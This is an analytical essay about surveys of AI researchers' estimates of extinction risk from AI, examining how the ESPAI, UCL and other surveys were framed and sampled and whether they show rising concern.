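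On 3 September, Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. He drew it up with Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days later, Sanders cited the warnings that followed as further support for the bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted him as writing that even the people who build AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He also arranged for Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators of both parties in private on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

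Sanders generally reported his experts' views accurately. The weakness of this kind of evidence is that the same few people appear repeatedly. Bengio signed the CAIS statement, testified to the Senate, reviewed the British discussion paper before publication and chaired the international report, and Sanders quoted him in both the post and the letter. A survey counts each respondent once, but a legislator who read all of these sources might count five or six expert warnings where there was largely one expert.

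### From a 5% chance to a law

In September 2026, William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives in Michigan, argued for a pause on new AI models and data centers. In a video that Common Dreams quoted, he said that if there is "even a 5% chance" of a bioweapon getting loose, authoritarians using AI to entrench their power, or a rogue AI wrecking the economy, "that risk is too great". His figure matches ESPAI's usual median, but he wasn't citing the survey, and none of his three disasters is human extinction.

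With extinction in their place, the argument becomes much harder to dismiss. Suppose a law would cut the chance of everyone dying by a fifth. If the chance is 5%, the law brings it down to 4%, and one percentage point of eight billion people is 80 million deaths avoided on average. If the survey's figure is a hundred times too high, the same law still avoids 800,000. So an advocate of regulation can admit that the respondents are poor forecasters and lose very little. (The calculation treats the whole 5% as literal extinction, which the wording of the questions doesn't.)

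The case for the law would fail, however, if the error were large enough. In its FAQ, AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A 5% chance divided by a million is 1 in 20 million, and at those odds the imaginary law would prevent about 80 deaths. Almost any serious regulation would cost more than that benefit was worth.

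This is the best evidence for the objection that rough guesses can't set policy. AI Impacts doubts that it applies to ESPAI. A respondent who means one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the others, though more thought might be expected to lower the numbers if they were merely careless. Both points are reasonable, but they are inferences about what respondents probably meant. Asking a random half of the next wave the "1 in X" question would be a better test.

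Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies more broadly that governments cannot avoid guessing. "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future," she writes, and a government that lets a technology rush ahead is guessing about benefits and harms just as much as one that regulates it. Where there is no trustworthy model, she would often prefer the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a reason not to ignore the danger until the numbers are better, but it doesn't make the 5% figure more accurate, and Grace doesn't claim that it does.

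Her other defence is that the survey refutes the belief that nobody working in AI is worried. This defence is stronger because it doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate. The CAIS statement also refutes that belief, but the survey shows that the worry extends well beyond the people whose names appear in press releases.

Other critics are less concerned with the figures' accuracy than with their effect on priorities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws research and regulation away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. The British annex contains a similar warning. But of the scenarios they were shown, ESPAI respondents worried most about false information, so legislators who take the whole survey seriously also have reason to act on present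 harms.

Even an accurate 5% estimate would leave most of the case for a slowdown unproved. Campaigners would also have to show that a slowdown would lower the risk and would not, for example, hand the lead to less careful developers. Researchers who build AI have no special knowledge of that. Their answers to the 2023 survey also did not support the campaigners' conclusion, since slightly more of them put their hopes in faster progress than in slower progress. A large majority did want society to give safety research a higher priority, which is close to what the British officials recommended without using any probability.

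In a 2026 survey, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked national security professionals directly whether the danger from AI was great enough to act on. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the level at which they themselves would push for action. That result doesn't measure how high the probability is, since one person's threshold may be 1% and another's 20%. But it does connect a belief about risk to a view about policy, whereas anyone who quotes ESPAI's 5% in support of a law has to argue separately that a 5% risk justifies it.

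## Whether the surveys show a real rise in concern

In November 2026, Sandle reported that most of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI, and wrote that unease about its pace was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". "No longer" implies that researchers used to be calmer. ESPAI is the best place to check this, because AI Impacts has asked some of the same questions since 2016. The answers to several of them changed a good deal between 2016 and 2023, but the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

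### Signs of a rise

Several survey answers support the view that concern has grown. According to Grace and colleagues, 49% of respondents in 2016 wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, compared with 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described the problem that an advanced system may do exactly what a person asks and still miss what they meant. Later respondents rated this problem as more important, more urgent and harder to solve than respondents had in 2016, and by 2023 more than half called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field. The median chance that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

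The forecast date for HLMI also moved earlier. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. Fourteen months later, that year was 2047, 13 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, it had moved by only one year. The subtitle of AI Impacts' 2024 results includes the words "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecasts have moved earlier again.

The 13-year shift doesn't seem to come from how the question was worded. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents how likely HLMI is by certain years, and the other half in which year it will reach a certain probability. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away and the second group put it 17 years away, which is a large framing effect. But even 34 years is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

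Some researchers look forward to HLMI, so an earlier expected date doesn't necessarily show more concern. It does leave less time to solve any safety problems, so someone whose view of the danger hasn't changed may still find the situation more urgent. The other forecasts are also less dramatic. The expected year for automating every occupation moved later between 2016 and 2022, and then earlier. For 15 of the 18 specific tasks that AI Impacts had already asked about in 2016, respondents in the later waves expected a longer wait than the 2016 respondents had.

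### The same questions in three waves

The table has only questions that AI Impacts repeated. A dash means that Grace and colleagues and the results pages don't give the number.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, median chance | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean chance | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Extremely bad outcome, share giving at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
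| Extremely good outcome, median chance | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which automation of every occupation has a 50% chance | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The evidence against a rise is in the first three rows. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey from June to August and its 2023 survey in October. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the Center for AI Safety published the CAIS statement. If these events had made researchers more afraid of extinction, their answers to the five-outcome question should have shown it. Instead, the median stayed the same, the mean fell by five percentage points, and the share giving at least 10% fell by ten points.

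Support for safety research doesn't show an effect of 2023 either. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT, and the two-point rise since then could easily be chance, because only 263 people answered that question in 2022.

Comparing answers to different questions can make the fall look like a rise. The mean was 14% on the five-outcome question in 2022 and 16.2% on the general wording of the extinction-or-disempowerment questions in 2023. But the 2023 respondents, a random half of whom answered the general wording, gave a mean of 9% on the five-outcome question. The gap between the two questions in 2023 is therefore larger than the change in the five-outcome mean from 2022 to 2023.

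Chance can't explain the fall in the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, since with 559 answers in 2022 it would move that share by only about four points in either direction. Dropouts are a more likely explanation. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, but in 2022 only 73% did, and 179 of the 738 didn't answer the five-outcome question. If the people who dropped out were less concerned than the rest, the 2022 figure of 48% was too high. But this could explain the whole fall only if no more than about 12 of those 179 would have answered 10% or more, compared with nearly half of the people who did answer. Dropouts may therefore explain some of the fall, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

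The new venues seem to have made little difference to the results. Of the 2023 participants, 58% had published at one of the two original conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. Turnover among authors is harder to account for. AI Impacts sends each wave to people who published in the previous year and doesn't follow the same individuals over time, so a change between waves may mean that researchers changed their minds or that different people were publishing.

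The constant median is also weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The median reaches 10% only when at least half of respondents answer 10% or more, so the share giving such answers could fall from 48% to 38% without changing it. If that share had been three points higher in 2022, the median would have been 10%, and headlines in January 2024 might have reported that researchers' fear of extinction had halved.

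That headline would also have been wrong, because Grace and colleagues report that the mean chance of an extremely good outcome fell slightly too, so the answers moved away from both extremes. The medians on the general and loss-of-control wordings were the same in both years. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which used the same five outcomes and surveyed authors from the same two conferences, found a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome. With that survey included, the medians are 5, 2, 5 and 5%, which show no clear trend in either direction.

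Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner and to want more safety research, but there is no good evidence that they came to think extinction more likely. These findings are compatible, because a researcher who has always put the risk at 5% might well want more safety work once HLMI seems 13 years closer.

### The people who stayed away

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

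Dietterich's refusal to take part involves two separate problems. If the questions nudge people towards disaster, respondents' answers will be too high, which is a framing effect. There is also non-response bias if sceptics like him decline while worried colleagues take part, which makes the average too high even when the questions are neutral.

His specific complaint about framing matters little, because the extinction-or-disempowerment questions don't ask anyone to assume HLMI, and their medians are at least as high as the five-outcome question's. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. His broader complaint is harder to answer, because every version of the question asks for the probability of extinction, which itself suggests that extinction is a serious possibility. Tim van Erven,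 a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part, partly because the survey didn't specify how extinction would come about, but his answers are still in the data.

Selection can greatly distort survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which the organizers of an event at Harvard put a slightly altered version of the general wording to their audience. The median answer before the event was in the range of 40% to 60%, roughly ten times the ESPAI figure. Small changes to the question and two years of AI progress may account for some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are not typical.

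AI Impacts tried to avoid this with its vague invitation. It also points out that about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few of them can have quit when they reached the extinction questions. But that figure excludes Dietterich, who never became a respondent. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and AI Impacts argues that most of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first comes up.

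An excess of worried volunteers didn't produce the 5% median on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else. They are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire out of fear for humanity.

The surveys may still be missing sceptics like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and rejected the premise. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though it doubts that the number is so high. If it is, and 150 of 1,000 people invited answer, then 85 of the 850 who don't are sceptics, who we can assume would all have said 0%. If the other 765 think like the respondents, 58% of 915 people, or 531, would give an extremely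 bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That is 53% of the thousand, so the median is still 5%. The median is therefore fairly robust, but it would drop below 5% if there were 140 such sceptics instead of 85.

Other groups were missing for more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who criticized the 2022 figures), told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted more junior people, though Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts also found that women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were under-represented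 too, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their low participation made the results look less alarming.

Selection bias would cast more doubt on the 5% figure than on the comparison between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If the bias was equally strong in both years, it would raise both sets of answers and leave the difference between them about the same. It could hide a real rise only if sceptics had become more willing to take part in 2023, or worried researchers less willing.

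### What the 3% measures

The survey people most often contrast with ESPAI comes from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues against asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe, because this treats them as having special access to the future and hides their uncertainty. The survey instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

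O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 authors from an online repository of research papers and e-mailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, in the summer of 2024. The list was broader than ESPAI's and included social scientists who study AI, which partly addresses another of Margaret Mitchell's complaints, that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics. They analysed 4,260 responses.

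The UCL team gives its response rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts, in defending its own survey, puts the UCL rate at 4%. Both numbers are correct, because the first counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and the second counts only the responses that the team analysed. The fairest comparison is between completion rates, which were about 5% of those invited for the UCL survey (5,318 people) and about 13% for ESPAI in 2023. The UCL team offered no payment and acknowledges that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

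The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers (about 126). The most common category, malicious use, came up in only 10.6%.

The UCL survey's 3% doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because the 3% is a proportion of people and the 5% is a probability. Even if every researcher believed that AI had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, the UCL figure would be zero if they all worried more about something likelier or closer. The results on misinformation show how much the form of the question matters. In the UCL survey, 8.8% of answers mentioned it as the greatest worry, which doesn't mean the other respondents were unconcerned about it. In ESPAI, where respondents could express concern about as many scenarios as they liked, 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

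The category is also narrower than the ESPAI questions. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "disempowerment" (1.0%) and "alignment and control" (4.0%) separately, whereas ESPAI's questions combine disempowerment with extinction, and one version mentions loss of control. All three categories together would total at most 8.4%, still a small minority.

Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) has a false headline, because 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry. The article is also wrong to treat it as a fact that "most researchers aren't worried about existential risk". The same reasoning would mean that only 4.5% of researchers worry about bias and only 1.3% about the environment, yet just 1.4% told the UCL team that nothing about AI worried them.

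The researchers themselves encouraged the mistake. Their paper says that only 3% "prioritise" existential risks, which is fair. But their popular article from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. A question about people's greatest worry can't show that they aren't concerned about other risks.

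The 3% figure shows that extinction is rarely foremost in researchers' minds, which the median of 5% could not show. The team has asked the question only once, so the result can't show whether concern has risen or fallen.

### Newer surveys and the pace of AI

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), seems to show the opposite. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Intelligibberish quotes this figure in the same article as the 3%. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and worries mostly about privacy could also agree with Field's statement. The sample is small, and there is no earlier round to compare it with.

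*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports later interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees also said that people in universities were more sceptical than people inside the companies about the idea of AI improving itself. A survey that reaches more company staff than the last one could therefore find more alarm even if nobody had changed their mind. More than three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organizations. By contrast, all 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, worked for frontier AI companies.

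The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 may be the best sign yet of a change since 2023, but it isn't directly comparable with ESPAI. In his summary, he reports a majority for slowing or stopping frontier AI, but he doesn't name the survey or give its sample or question wording. Even with those details, there would be no identical ESPAI question to compare it with, because none of the first three waves asked whether anyone should slow or stop frontier development.

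The closest figures rise over time, but the increase from the first to the second would be expected even if opinion had not changed, because the questions differed. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the UCL survey a year later, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Sandle's later figure was "more than half". The 35% excludes the 27% of ESPAI respondents who were happiest with the current speed, but many of them could have rejected "as quickly as possible" a year later without changing their minds.
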